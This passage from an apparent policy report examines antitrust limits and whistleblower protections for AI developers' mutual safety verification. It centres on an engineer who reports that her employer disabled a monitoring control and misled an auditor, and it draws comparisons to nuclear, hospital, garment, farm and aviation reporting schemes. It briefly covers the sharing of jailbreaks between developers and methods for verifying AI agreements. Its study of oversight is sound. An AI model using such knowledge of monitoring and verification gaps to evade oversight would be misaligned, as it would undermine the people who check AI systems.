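A federal appeals court applied this approach to oil companies' salary surveys in *Todd v. Exxon* (2001). The court was more suspicious of sharing information that was current, specific to one company and hidden from the public, especially in a market with few competitors.

The engineer's message about the six-week lapse has all of these features. It is less dangerous because a gap in monitoring tells a rival very little about what to charge or how much to produce. The danger increases if she explains that her employer switched off the control to free up computing capacity for a June launch.

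### A tip from one engineer

If the engineer writes to a rival without being asked, there is normally no agreement between the two companies, because her employer doesn't know about the message and would have forbidden it. The rival doesn't enter a conspiracy by reading the message, tightening its own controls or doing nothing.

A tip to a rival can become the start of an agreement to limit output if the rival's chief executive then calls the insider's chief executive and they agree that both companies will delay their next models. A senior executive who sends a tip has to be more careful than an engineer, because the company may be responsible for what the executive proposes. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against an invitation to collude even if the other company never accepts it.

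European law is stricter about receiving information. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a company that accepts commercially sensitive information from a competitor without objecting may have to show that it didn't use the information. An engineer acting without authority doesn't speak for her employer, so her tip probably doesn't trigger this rule. A rival in the EU would still be wise to reply in writing that it doesn't want commercial information.

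Even if competition law has no objection to the engineer's message, her employer can still fire her for sending it.

### A standing channel between rivals

A permanent channel for rivals to receive reports from one another's staff is different because the companies have agreed to create it. A court would probably apply the rule of reason and examine what information passes through the channel and what the companies use it for.

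The competition-law risk depends largely on which commitment the channel helps to enforce. Under the Joint Commitment, the companies promised to run controls and have them checked, which doesn't limit what they sell. A channel that tells rivals whether a company kept such a promise could even help competition by letting customers trust a developer's safety claims. A promise to pause development is much riskier. Cartels tend to collapse when members cheat in secret, so a channel that exposes cheating can make an unlawful limit on output last longer.

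Felstead calls this the central difficulty with a coordinated pause. Verification, duties to notify and consequences for defection would make the pause effective, but they are also evidence of an agreement between competitors. He thinks the pause would be easier to defend if each developer contracted separately with a shared auditor. Even then, one company's failed test would stop another company's work, so the separate contracts could still operate as a joint restriction.

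Companies can't count on safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The decision is a serious problem for developers who argue that competition in AI is itself too dangerous, but less of one for a reporting channel if the developers can show that the channel leaves them free to compete on price, features and release dates.

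### A forum that punishes a member

Suppose an industry forum receives the engineer's report, finds that her employer broke its promise and expels the company. The employer could call the expulsion a group boycott, an agreement by competitors to deny another company something it needs to compete.

Expulsion alone is not always illegal. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), a buying cooperative expelled an office-supplies retailer without a hearing. The Supreme Court declined to treat the expulsion as per se illegal unless the cooperative had market power or controlled something essential to competition. A forum that mostly shares research papers probably doesn't control anything essential. One that shares warnings about attacks on AI models might, since a developer without those warnings could be less secure than its rivals.

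An agreement to stop supplying the member would carry much more legal risk. Nvidia sells the chips that developers depend on, and Google sells computing capacity to Anthropic. If forum members jointly cut off a company that broke its commitments, they would come close to a classic boycott. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), dress designers refused to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs, and the guild ran its own tribunals to decide who had broken the rules. The Supreme Court held the scheme unlawful and said it would be unlawful even if the copying was itself illegal. A forum therefore can't justify a boycott just by proving that the engineer's report was true.

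The forum's legal risk also depends on who judges the report. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), an executive at a company that made boiler safety devices helped write an inquiry to a standards body about a type of device that a competitor sold. The executive also sat on the responsible committee, whose chairman sent a reply that the company's salespeople used to suggest that the competitor's device was unsafe. The Supreme Court held the standards body liable. The forum would run a similar risk if employees of rival developers judged the report about the engineer's company.

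The forum could lower the risk by giving the accused company notice, a hearing and an appeal, and by having people with no stake in a rival judge the case. It could then publish its finding and let each member decide separately whether to keep doing business with the company.

### What the Frontier Model Forum shares

The most developed channel between AI developers is the information-sharing agreement that all members of the Frontier Model Forum signed in March 2025. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the members as Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Nvidia and xAI signed the Joint Commitment but are not on this list.

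The agreement is voluntary and covers three kinds of information:

- vulnerabilities and exploitable flaws, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data;
- threats, such as people trying to gain unauthorised access to a model, and the methods they use;
- "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or to act autonomously.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, which include improving safeguards, testing models and preparing for incidents. The Forum has built legal and technical systems to keep the exchange confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. Members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, according to the Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update*. The Forum also planned to try sharing with other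 frontier developers.

The Forum's published descriptions don't mention broken commitments or reports from individual employees. The engineer could argue that a disabled control is a "weakness" that compromises a model's safety, but the examples are mostly outside attacks, and her employer is the party that agreed to share information. The permitted uses also don't include investigating or disciplining another member. The full agreement might cover more, but *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, a forum comment, points out that it isn't public.

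Accepting reports from company staff might damage the information sharing that the Forum already does. Its 2026 paper warns that sharing depends heavily on trust and quickly loses value if participants fear penalties, legal liability or a competitive disadvantage. A company that expects its own employees to report it through the Forum may become less willing to share a new jailbreak there. A separate body for complaints would avoid this problem.

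### The debate over an exemption

The antitrust agencies offer little guidance on such arrangements. In December 2024 the FTC and the Department of Justice (DOJ) withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors, over the dissent of Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC. The agencies opened an inquiry into possible new guidance in February 2026, and the FTC asked for comments on information and data sharing, among other topics. In July the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described the revision as still under way. Antitrust experts on the Chamber's panel were still asking for guidance on AI safety in November.

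The question became more urgent in September, when Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers had to slow the growth of AI capabilities. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). Within days, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI of illegally agreeing to slow development, possibly harming paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The case shows how quickly private plaintiffs can act, although public support for the same policy doesn't prove an agreement.

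Congress has considered a much narrower measure. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) describes a July bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff that would exempt AI developers from antitrust law when they share information about threats. Senators had also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). An exemption for threat information might not cover a report that a company broke its own promise.

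The companies also asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed this as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse.

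Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption. They argued that the rule of reason can already separate narrow safety work from collusion, and that industries have often used safety as cover for standards that hurt competitors. One suggested that a standards organisation could handle safety concerns under existing law. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, also argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests. Members of the Frontier Model Forum began sharing sensitive safety information without a special AI exemption, which supports their case.

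Supporters of new protection reply that companies avoid cooperation they could probably defend because they don't want to spend years defending it in court. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) proposes new agency guidance or a narrow exemption. He notes that OpenAI and Anthropic tested only publicly released models in their 2025 joint evaluation, possibly because they feared scrutiny. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market research group, wants the agencies to create a safe harbour for AI safety and security. The Mercatus Center has asked for clearer guidance on safety testing and standards, and Anthropic asked for guidance as early as 2023.

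Guidance would only partly solve the problem its supporters describe, because it can reassure companies about the DOJ and FTC, but state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can still sue. Existing law and a letter from the DOJ may be enough for a channel that reports only whether a control was running, but companies would need Congress to act if the channel enforced a joint pause.

### The existing routes

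A company can ask the DOJ for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. In 2000 the department told the Electric Power Research Institute that it didn't plan to challenge an exchange of security information between energy companies. The institute had excluded prices, capacity and future plans from the exchange, which makes the letter a good model for AI developers.

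Congress has also reduced the legal risk for some kinds of cooperation. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying joint ventures under the rule of reason, and limits damages to the actual loss if the venture has notified the government. A 2004 amendment extended similar protection to standards organisations, including when they check whether products meet a standard. But an organisation qualifies only if its procedures are open and balanced and include an appeal. A members-only group of developers would struggle to show that it meets these conditions.

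| Route | What it protects | Main limit for a reporting channel |
|---|---|---|
| DOJ business review letter | Shows whether the DOJ currently intends to sue | Doesn't bind states or private plaintiffs |
| FTC advisory opinion | Gives similar reassurance about the FTC | Doesn't bind states or private plaintiffs |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Rule of reason; actual damages after notification | Excludes agreements that restrict output |
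| 2004 standards amendment | Similar protection for a qualifying standards organisation | Doesn't protect the companies that take part in it |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Antitrust exemption for sharing cyber threats and defences | Covers a lapse only if it concerns cybersecurity |
| 2014 DOJ and FTC statement on cybersecurity | Reassurance about sharing technical threat information | Doesn't clearly cover AI safety failures |

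The 2015 Act has an expiry date, and Congress let it lapse for several weeks in 2025 before reviving it. A company should check that the Act is in force before relying on it.

### Designing a channel that carries less risk

An independent intermediary can receive the engineer's full report, check it and pass on only the result. Rivals might learn that "the company did not run its monitoring control from 2 March to 13 April and has since restored it", but they wouldn't see the logs, the design of the control or the reason for the lapse. This would also reduce the rivals' exposure to trade-secret claims.

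Using an intermediary does not remove the competition-law risk if the intermediary passes on the wrong information. The DOJ sued Agri Stats, which collected data from meat producers and distributed it among them. The DOJ alleged that the data helped producers raise prices and reduce output, and the case ended in a settlement, according to the American Action Forum. An AI verifier would need to remove information about prices, customers, pay and product plans from anything it told rivals. It should mention a release date only if the commitment itself concerns one, such as when a company promised to finish a safety test before launch.

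The Competitive Enterprise Institute quotes Alden Abbott, a former FTC general counsel, who proposed a list of features that should disqualify a collaboration from protection. They include agreements on prices, output, wages or customers; restraints unrelated to the collaboration's purpose; and exclusion without a technical or investment-based reason.

To stop insiders from using tips to win jobs, rival developers might agree never to hire anyone who reports to them. Even if well meant, that agreement would restrict competition for workers, and the DOJ has prosecuted companies for agreeing not to hire one another's staff. Each developer can set its own policy on job applicants who send it reports, but it shouldn't negotiate that policy with competitors.

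### Reporting that the scheme itself is collusive

An engineer who works on a verification scheme may discover that the companies are using it to agree on prices or hold back products. The Criminal Antitrust Anti-Retaliation Act of 2020 protects employees, contractors and agents who report such conduct to the federal government. It also protects reports to a supervisor, or to someone working for the employer who has authority to investigate. The engineer is protected even if she is wrong, as long as she reasonably believes that the companies are committing a crime under the Sherman Act.

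The Act doesn't protect reports of violations that are only civil. It clearly covers a report of price-fixing, but may not cover a report of a careless exchange of information that a court would judge under the rule of reason. It also excludes anyone who planned and initiated the violation. An insider whose employer retaliates has 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor, and can go to federal court if the department doesn't decide within 180 days of the complaint.

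This Act covers reports to the FTC and DOJ. Its list of recipients does not include a state attorney general, an industry forum or a rival developer, even if the rival is a victim of the collusion.

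## How private inspection bodies in other industries protect informants

American law sometimes protects people who report to a private body. A California hospital may not punish a nurse for reporting it to its private accreditor. Garment and farm workers have similar protection under contracts that bind their employers' customers. Pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, and the aviation regulator limits the penalty in return. Nuclear power is the closest parallel to mutual verification between AI developers, because operators' staff inspect one another's plants, but the law on what workers may tell those inspectors is unsettled.

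### Hospital accreditation

Private accreditors inspect most American hospitals. The largest is the Joint Commission, which has no connection to the AI companies' Joint Commitment. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, can treat a hospital accredited by the Commission as meeting Medicare's conditions, so losing accreditation could be very expensive.

Section 1278.5 of California's Health and Safety Code puts accreditors on the list of protected recipients. According to the text on FindLaw, a hospital may not retaliate against an employee, doctor, other health care worker or patient for presenting a "grievance, complaint, or report" to:

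- the facility or its medical staff;
- "an entity or agency responsible for accrediting or evaluating the facility";
- any other governmental entity.

The section also protects people who cooperate with an accreditor's investigation into the quality of care.

If the engineer ran a hospital's alarm system, and managers told the accreditor that the alarms had worked during six weeks when they were off, she could report this to the accreditor and be protected. She wouldn't have to show that anyone had broken a law, because the section is meant to encourage reports of "suspected unsafe patient care and conditions". At an AI developer, California's general whistleblower statute wouldn't protect a report to a private inspection body, and it covers only reports of suspected lawbreaking.

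The section also makes retaliation somewhat easier to prove. If a hospital punishes a worker within 120 days of her complaint, and responsible staff knew of the complaint, the court presumes retaliation. The presumption is fairly weak, because the hospital can rebut it by producing evidence of another reason for the punishment, and the worker must then prove her case in the usual way.

An employee who wins can get her job back, along with lost wages and legal costs. The state can also impose a civil penalty of up to $25,000, and a wilful violation is a misdemeanour with a fine of up to $75,000. These sums are small for a large hospital and would be trivial for a frontier AI developer.

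The leading case is *Fahlen v. Sutter Central Valley Hospitals*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 2014. A kidney specialist said the hospital had ended his right to practise there because he complained about nurses' treatment of his patients. The hospital argued that he first had to get a court to overturn its internal decision against him. The court disagreed and let him sue under section 1278.5. The ruling matters for anyone whose employer can present retaliation as the result of a formal review. But Fahlen had complained within the hospital, so the court did not rule on the section's wording about accreditors.

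The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 322* (2019) also gave hospital employees the right to discuss possible violations and safety concerns with an inspector in private. The right covers only inspections by the state health department, so a worker who wants to speak privately to an accreditor's inspector has to rely on the general ban on retaliation.

The Joint Commission has its own rule, which applies in every state. Hospitals must teach staff that they may report safety concerns to the commission without being punished, and must not punish those who do. According to Relias Media's *ED Accreditation Update*, the commission later clarified that the rule had always covered physicians too. Another rule requires hospitals to give the commission accurate information and defines falsification to include omissions. Anyone who reports that managers misled the inspectors is therefore reporting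 a breach of the accreditation rules themselves.

A nurse who loses her job gets no compensation under the commission's rule. The commission's main sanction is to change the hospital's accreditation, which it has seldom withdrawn. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2017 that about 350 accredited hospitals violated Medicare requirements in 2014, and that the commission revoked accreditation in fewer than 1% of such cases. A hospital that knows this has less to fear from breaking the rule on retaliation. The nurse in California is much better off because the statute also protects her.

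### Nuclear operators that inspect one another

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. INPO sets standards, inspects plants and presses operators to improve. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the plants and enforces the law.

INPO borrows many of its inspectors from the companies it inspects. According to the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), which includes a chapter by INPO, INPO has about 375 staff, including employees on loan from operators for 18 to 24 months. It also expected to borrow about 650 people from the industry for short assignments in 2025. A full peer review has traditionally involved a team of 18 to 25 experts. INPO rates each plant from 1 to 5 and gives the results to the operating company's chief executive.

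A plant worker who speaks frankly to one of these visitors may be talking to another operator's employee. This resembles the engineer's message to a rival developer, except that the worker's employer invited the visitor, and power companies rarely compete for customers as directly as AI developers do.

#### Does the nuclear whistleblower law cover reports to INPO?

Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act explicitly protects nuclear workers who notify their employer, testify, or start or cause a proceeding to enforce nuclear safety law. A final clause covers workers who help in "any other action to carry out the purposes" of that law. Because this clause names no recipient, a worker who spoke to INPO could argue that it applies.

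The Labor Department has interpreted the section broadly. OSHA's *Investigator’s Desk Aid to the Energy Reorganization Act (ERA) Whistleblower Protection Provision*, a guide for the officials who investigate these complaints, says protected reports can go to the employer, regulators, Congress, the news media "and others under certain circumstances". In one of its examples, a worker tells a private party about a hazard, and the private party tells federal regulators, who then investigate.

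INPO is absent from the entries on private individuals, campaign groups and the press in the U.S. Department of Labor's *USDOL/OALJ Nuclear and Environmental Whistleblower Digest*, a collection of rulings last updated in 2015. No published decision appears to have settled whether a report to INPO is protected. The nearest rulings, some of them under similar environmental statutes, point in different directions:

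- In *Floyd v. Arizona Public Service* (1994), the Secretary of Labor protected a worker who gave a reporter documents about safety at a nuclear plant.
- In *Scott v. Alyeska* (1995), the Secretary protected giving information to a private person who would pass it to the responsible agencies.
- In *Ferguson v. Weststar* (2000), a worker told a neighbour about unsafe paint removal, and the neighbour emailed officials without the worker's knowledge. A Labor Department judge held that the worker was protected.
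- In *Nunn v. Duke Power* (1987), the Secretary indicated that merely contacting a campaign group wasn't enough, though the worker might be able to connect the contact to protected activity.
- In *Simon v. Simmons Foods* (1995), a worker discussed contaminated chicken feed with a contractor. The Secretary considered this too remote from the purposes of the statutes, and a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal on the ground that the company would have fired him anyway for false statements.

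A worker who told an INPO team about a hazard would have a good argument for legal protection if the NRC then heard about it and investigated. Her argument would be weaker if the information stayed inside INPO, although she could say that inspecting plants for safety carries out the purposes of the law. Telling INPO serves those purposes much more directly than telling a neighbour.

These rulings protect informants far more than *Tides*, the case of the Boeing auditors who went to the press. The statutes differ, since Sarbanes-Oxley has no clause about carrying out its purposes. But most of the broad nuclear and environmental rulings came from the Labor Department, and a federal court today might well read the text more strictly. One appeals court upheld a broad reading in *Stone & Webster v. Herman* (1997). It protected a foreman who had told his co-workers about a fire-safety problem, because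 his comments had "a public dimension" and fitted a longer pattern of protected reports.

The content of a report to INPO could be as much of an obstacle to legal protection as the recipient. Courts have held that the final clause covers only actions that implicate safety "definitively and specifically". In *Sanders v. Energy Northwest* (2014), a court refused to protect a worker's proposals about security badges, which he had made to save time and money. INPO's standards deliberately go beyond what the regulations require, so a plant can fall short of them and still obey the law. A worker who told INPO about poor teamwork in the control room would have to explain how it endangered the reactor. An AI engineer who reports a broken voluntary commitment has a similar problem.

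#### Enforcement and secrecy

A nuclear worker punished for making a report has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department, which can order reinstatement, back pay, damages and legal fees. As in California, she needs to show only that her report contributed to the punishment. The NRC can separately fine the operator, but it can't restore her job or wages.

In one case, the U.S. Department of Labor ordered the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company, to reinstate an employee who had raised nuclear safety concerns and to pay $123,460 in back wages. In October 2020, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) fined TVA $606,942 for reprisals against two former employees, according to Nuclear News' *TVA fined over employee protection violations* (2020).

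An NRC licensing board dismissed retaliation violations the following year, apparently in the same dispute as the fine. Morgan Lewis' *NRC's Atomic Safety and Licensing Board Dismisses Violations of NRC's Anti-Retaliation Regulation* (2021) reports that the board also held that paid leave alone is not retaliation. An employer can therefore remove an informant from the plant temporarily with little legal risk.

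Workers use these protections. The NRC opened 28% more retaliation investigations in fiscal year 2016 than the year before, according to Csedrik and Accomando's *Increase in NRC OI Discrimination Investigations in FY 2016*. The increase could reflect more retaliation or more willingness to complain, and the figure doesn't show how many of the workers had spoken to INPO. A 1997 review by GAO, Congress's audit office, recorded some members' concern that the NRC and the Labor Department had not adequately protected nuclear workers.

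INPO keeps its inspection reports confidential, which encourages operators to be candid but makes it harder for a worker to find out what happened to her warning. In a letter that US Senator D'Amato (1990) forwarded to the NRC, a citizens' group complained that reports on the Seabrook plant had revealed problems that the NRC's licensing process never addressed. The group quoted an INPO memorandum that defended secrecy partly because publicity might pressure the NRC to take regulatory action on INPO's findings.

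A 1988 agreement attached to the letter let NRC staff read INPO's final reports and observe some inspections. It also said that the NRC would pursue INPO's findings mainly when they involved potentially significant safety problems and it had no other reasonable alternative. The NRC would treat an operator that found a violation through an INPO evaluation the same as one that found the violation on its own. A worker's warning to INPO could therefore reach the NRC, but the agreement did not guarantee that it would, and neither side could enforce the agreement.

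Campaigners fought the NRC in court for years to make the reports public. As the U.S. Department of Justice recounts, INPO had given the reports to the NRC voluntarily, and a trial court accepted that disclosure would make such information harder to get. An appeals panel sent the case back for more evidence, but in 1992 the full appeals court let the NRC keep the reports secret. The campaign group Public Citizen later compared 56 INPO documents with the NRC's own assessments of the same plants. It concluded that the NRC had failed to address issues in all eight areas INPO had evaluated, according to Energy Daily's *Public citizen slams NRC on nuclear inspections*.

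INPO still influences operators, because their mutual insurer considers its ratings when setting premiums and chief executives dislike scoring badly in front of their peers. That pressure makes operators fix their plants, but it also gives a plant manager a reason to resent anyone who tells inspectors about a fault they might otherwise have missed. If the manager fires that person, INPO can't order the manager to rehire them.

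### Garment factories and tomato farms

Garment workers get most of their protection from contracts with their employers' customers. The Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed in April 2013, killing more than 1,100 people, many of whom had been told to go to work despite cracks in the walls. Within weeks, clothing brands and two global union federations signed the Bangladesh Accord, a legally binding agreement that eventually covered more than 200 brands and about 1,600 factories. Its successor, the International Accord, began in 2021 and has since expanded to Pakistan.

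Independent engineers inspected the factories, and workers could complain confidentially about safety to the Accord's staff. The agreement also protected their right to refuse to enter a building they reasonably believed was unsafe. If a factory retaliated or refused to make repairs, the Accord warned it. A factory that still did not comply could no longer supply any of the signatory brands. More than a hundred factories lost their eligibility, mostly over repairs.

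The Accord handled more than a thousand complaints before a new Bangladeshi body, the RMG Sustainability Council, took over its local work in 2020. The Accord got some dismissed workers reinstated with back pay. Many other complaints were outside its remit because they concerned wages or dismissals unrelated to safety.

The brands were bound too, and the unions could take a brand to arbitration and ask a court to enforce the result. The unions brought two cases in 2016, alleging that brands hadn't done enough to get their suppliers' factories repaired. Both settled, one for $2.3 million. An individual worker couldn't start an arbitration, so she depended on the unions to do it.

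The Accord was politically vulnerable. A factory that had lost its eligibility went to court in Bangladesh, and in 2018 the Accord faced an order to close its office there. The compromise was the new council, whose board includes factory owners alongside brands and unions, so employers now share control of the body that hears complaints about them. The council kept the inspections and the complaints system, but labour groups worried that it would be less independent.

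The Fair Food Program puts the same kind of commercial pressure on American farms. The Coalition of Immokalee Workers, a farm workers' organisation in Florida, developed it for the state's tomato industry, where it took full effect in 2011. McDonald's, Walmart and other large buyers have agreed to pay a small premium for the produce and to stop buying from any farm the programme suspends.

A separate body, the Fair Food Standards Council, inspects the farms and runs a 24-hour telephone line. Its inspectors try to interview at least half the workers at each farm, which makes it harder for a supervisor to guess who talked. The same inspectors answer the calls and investigate complaints, and they have handled a few thousand. The programme's code forbids retaliation. When inspectors find it, they can require the farm to reinstate the worker, pay lost wages and discipline the supervisor.

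Suspensions are rare, probably because a large tomato grower that loses several supermarket and restaurant chains at once may have nowhere else to sell a perishable crop. The programme is weaker where a farm has other customers, and Wendy's has long refused to join. Workers on farms outside the programme get nothing from it.

Neither scheme needed a new whistleblower statute. Employers comply because their customers have promised in advance to stop buying from them if an independent body requires it. Customers who made that decision themselves after a complaint would be tempted to keep a cheap supplier.

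### NASA's reporting system for aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington while approaching Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded in 1975 by inviting pilots and controllers to report such incidents. Many didn't trust the agency, because it could suspend their licences, so the FAA asked NASA to receive the reports instead. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in 1976. NASA is a federal agency, not a private verifier, but it is a useful precedent because it has the expertise to understand a report and no power to punish the person who wrote it.

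The process works as follows:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or cabin crew member sends NASA a report with their name on a detachable strip.
2. Analysts read the report and may call the person to ask questions.
3. NASA returns the strip as proof of the date and removes identifying details from the report.
4. It adds the report to a public database and warns the FAA or airlines about urgent hazards.

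FAA regulations bar the agency from using these reports in enforcement, except for information about accidents and crimes. The FAA will also waive a fine or suspension for someone who reported within ten days, if the violation was inadvertent, involved no crime or accident, and didn't show that the person was unfit to fly. The person must also have had no violation in the previous five years. The FAA can still record the violation.

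NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, far more than any other scheme discussed here. Reporting takes little effort, the promised protection is specific, and the system has a long record of keeping names secret. The reports show what kinds of error occur, but not how often, because people choose whether to send them. NASA also doesn't investigate whether each report is true.

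The promise covers only inadvertent violations. In *Ferguson v. NTSB* (1982), an airline captain had landed at the wrong airport in Wyoming and reported it to NASA. The Ninth Circuit still upheld his suspension. The crew had skipped obvious checks, so the court did not regard his conduct as inadvertent.

The system would suit the engineer badly because it is for people who report their own honest mistakes, and she wants to report that her employer lied. If a report describes a crime, NASA sends it to the Justice Department with the reporter's name attached. The FAA's promise also doesn't bind airlines. A pilot whose employer fires her for a report would have to rely on a separate aviation whistleblower statute, passed in 2000, which protects people who give safety information to their employer or the federal government. NASA is a federal agency, so the pilot would have a good case. An employee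 who writes to a private AI verifier would not have that advantage.

Airlines have also run reporting programmes with unions and the FAA, in which the airline itself promises to limit discipline. American Airlines' programme for pilots lapsed in 2008 after the airline and the union failed to agree on discipline. The FAA still wanted the reports, but it couldn't make the airline renew its promise.

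### Comparing the sources of protection

| Scheme | Who receives the report | What forbids or limits punishment | What the worker can get | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California hospitals | Accreditor, hospital or government | Statute that names accreditors | Reinstatement, lost wages, legal costs | Weak presumption and modest fines |
| Joint Commission's own rule | Joint Commission | Condition of accreditation | No personal remedy | Accreditor rarely uses its main sanction |
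| Nuclear power | INPO | Perhaps the final clause of section 211 | Reinstatement, back pay, damages and legal fees, if the clause applies | No clear ruling on reports to INPO |
| Bangladesh and International Accords | Accord staff or their local successor | Contract backed by loss of customers | Reinstatement and back pay through the factory | Limited to safety; factory owners now share control in Bangladesh |
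| Fair Food Program | Fair Food Standards Council | Contract backed by loss of customers | Reinstatement, lost wages and discipline for the supervisor | Covers only participating farms |
| NASA's reporting system | NASA | Regulator's promise | Waiver of a fine or suspension | Doesn't bind the employer |

Of these protections, a statute best helps a worker who has already lost her job, because she can sue her employer without relying on anyone else. Commercial penalties can work faster and cover voluntary standards, but the worker depends on the inspection body to act for her. The regulator's promise produces the most reports but protects against the narrowest range of risks.

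A California nurse has clear protection when she talks to the Joint Commission because the state's legislature named the accreditor in statute, while a nuclear worker may have none when she talks to INPO. Funding doesn't explain the differences very well, since hospitals pay the Joint Commission and operators pay INPO.

### What an AI verifier has and lacks

An external auditor under the Joint Commitment has some of the same advantages as these bodies. It is allowed to examine the company's controls, has the technical knowledge to understand a tip about them, and probably has to keep what it learns confidential.

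California's section 1278.5 protects people who report concerns to a body "responsible for accrediting or evaluating" a health facility. That phrase would describe an AI auditor well, but the section applies only to health facilities. The AI industry has no equivalent, even in Illinois, where the law will require large developers to have an audit. An AI company could also argue that California legislators knew how to protect reports to private evaluators and chose not to do so in SB 53.

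AI developers also don't face the commercial penalty that existed under the Accord, where a factory that retaliated risked losing its buyers. No group of large customers has promised to stop buying from a developer that punishes an informant. An AI auditor that complains about retaliation risks losing the developer as a client. The law on group boycotts also makes it hard for developers to copy the garment brands by threatening to stop doing business with one another.

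A promise like the FAA's would be hard to reproduce for AI engineers because they don't need a licence to work. The FAA's agreement not to suspend pilots is valuable to them, but an AI regulator has no such power over the engineer, who fears that her employer will fire her, cancel her equity or sue her. A government promise could help if she had taken part in the violation herself, for instance by confirming to the auditor that the control was running, but it wouldn't stop her employer from firing her.

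Hospitals and nuclear plants also have a regulator that can step in when the private inspector fails. If the Joint Commission ignores a nurse, she can go to the state health department or Medicare. A nuclear worker can go to the NRC. An AI engineer can write to a state attorney general or the FTC, but no federal agency licenses frontier models or routinely inspects them. An AI auditor is therefore more likely to be the only outsider who checks the control.

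Anonymity is also harder to provide. NASA can hide one pilot among many thousands, and farm inspectors interview so many workers that a supervisor may never work out who complained. Perhaps a dozen people at the engineer's company know that the monitoring control was off for six weeks, and fewer still know what managers told the auditor. Even if the auditor never reveals her name, its first question about those dates could identify her.

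## What mutual verification asks of insiders and what weak protection costs it

Even with expert staff and full access to the records, the auditor at the engineer's company might not know to ask about the missing six weeks. Rival developers face the same problem in a mutual-verification scheme, where they check, directly or through a verifier, that each keeps shared commitments. An outsider can test a released model or measure how much power a data centre uses, but will find it much harder to tell whether a control was running in March, whether a team skipped a test and reused an old result, or whether a manager gave an auditor a false answer.

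Employees can report all of these things, and they can also help verify vague promises. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) points out that whistleblowers and interviews can show whether a developer is following a loosely defined safety commitment, while technical methods can often check only narrow claims about a model. Much of the Joint Commitment is loosely defined, and no sensor can measure, for example, whether a company has really empowered an internal team to check its controls.

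Ganz and Koch cite an estimate that whistleblowers bring 40% of fraud to light in other industries, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. Fraud isn't the same as a safety lapse, and the estimate can't include fraud that was never detected. Still, judging by these figures, a verification scheme with auditors but no informants would probably miss a lot. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom requested, similarly argues that whistleblower protections can bring out information that developers don't disclose themselves.

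### How published proposals use insiders

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed plan, which has six largely independent "layers" of verification. Three are technical: security features in AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

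The technical layers need much more research, while the human ones could start soon. But Baker and colleagues consider it unclear how reliable the human layers are, because that depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are.

Their plan for confidential meetings tries to make reporting both safe and limited:

1. The inspected party regularly sends relevant employees to a nearby building that the verifier physically secures. Encrypted messages are not enough if an employer can film its staff or tamper with their computers.
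2. Every visit lasts equally long, so a whistleblower doesn't stand out by staying late.
3. The employee checks the employer's declarations about her own work, on a computer whose screen neither side's representative can see. She may spot a false statement even if she didn't know about a violation.
4. The two sides agree in advance what employees may reveal. They can describe a violation and say where to look, but can't hand over models, data or code. The sides also agree what the verifier may ask, so the company can find out from its staff if the verifier is fishing for secrets.

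This would suit the engineer well. She would attend as a matter of routine, and her short message would fit within the agreed limits. The verifier could also fix the weakness in her evidence by showing her the company's false statement, which she knows about only from a colleague.

Scher and Thiergart rate whistleblower programmes and interviews as highly feasible within a year. They propose asylum for whistleblowers and reporting channels that can withstand intense state surveillance.

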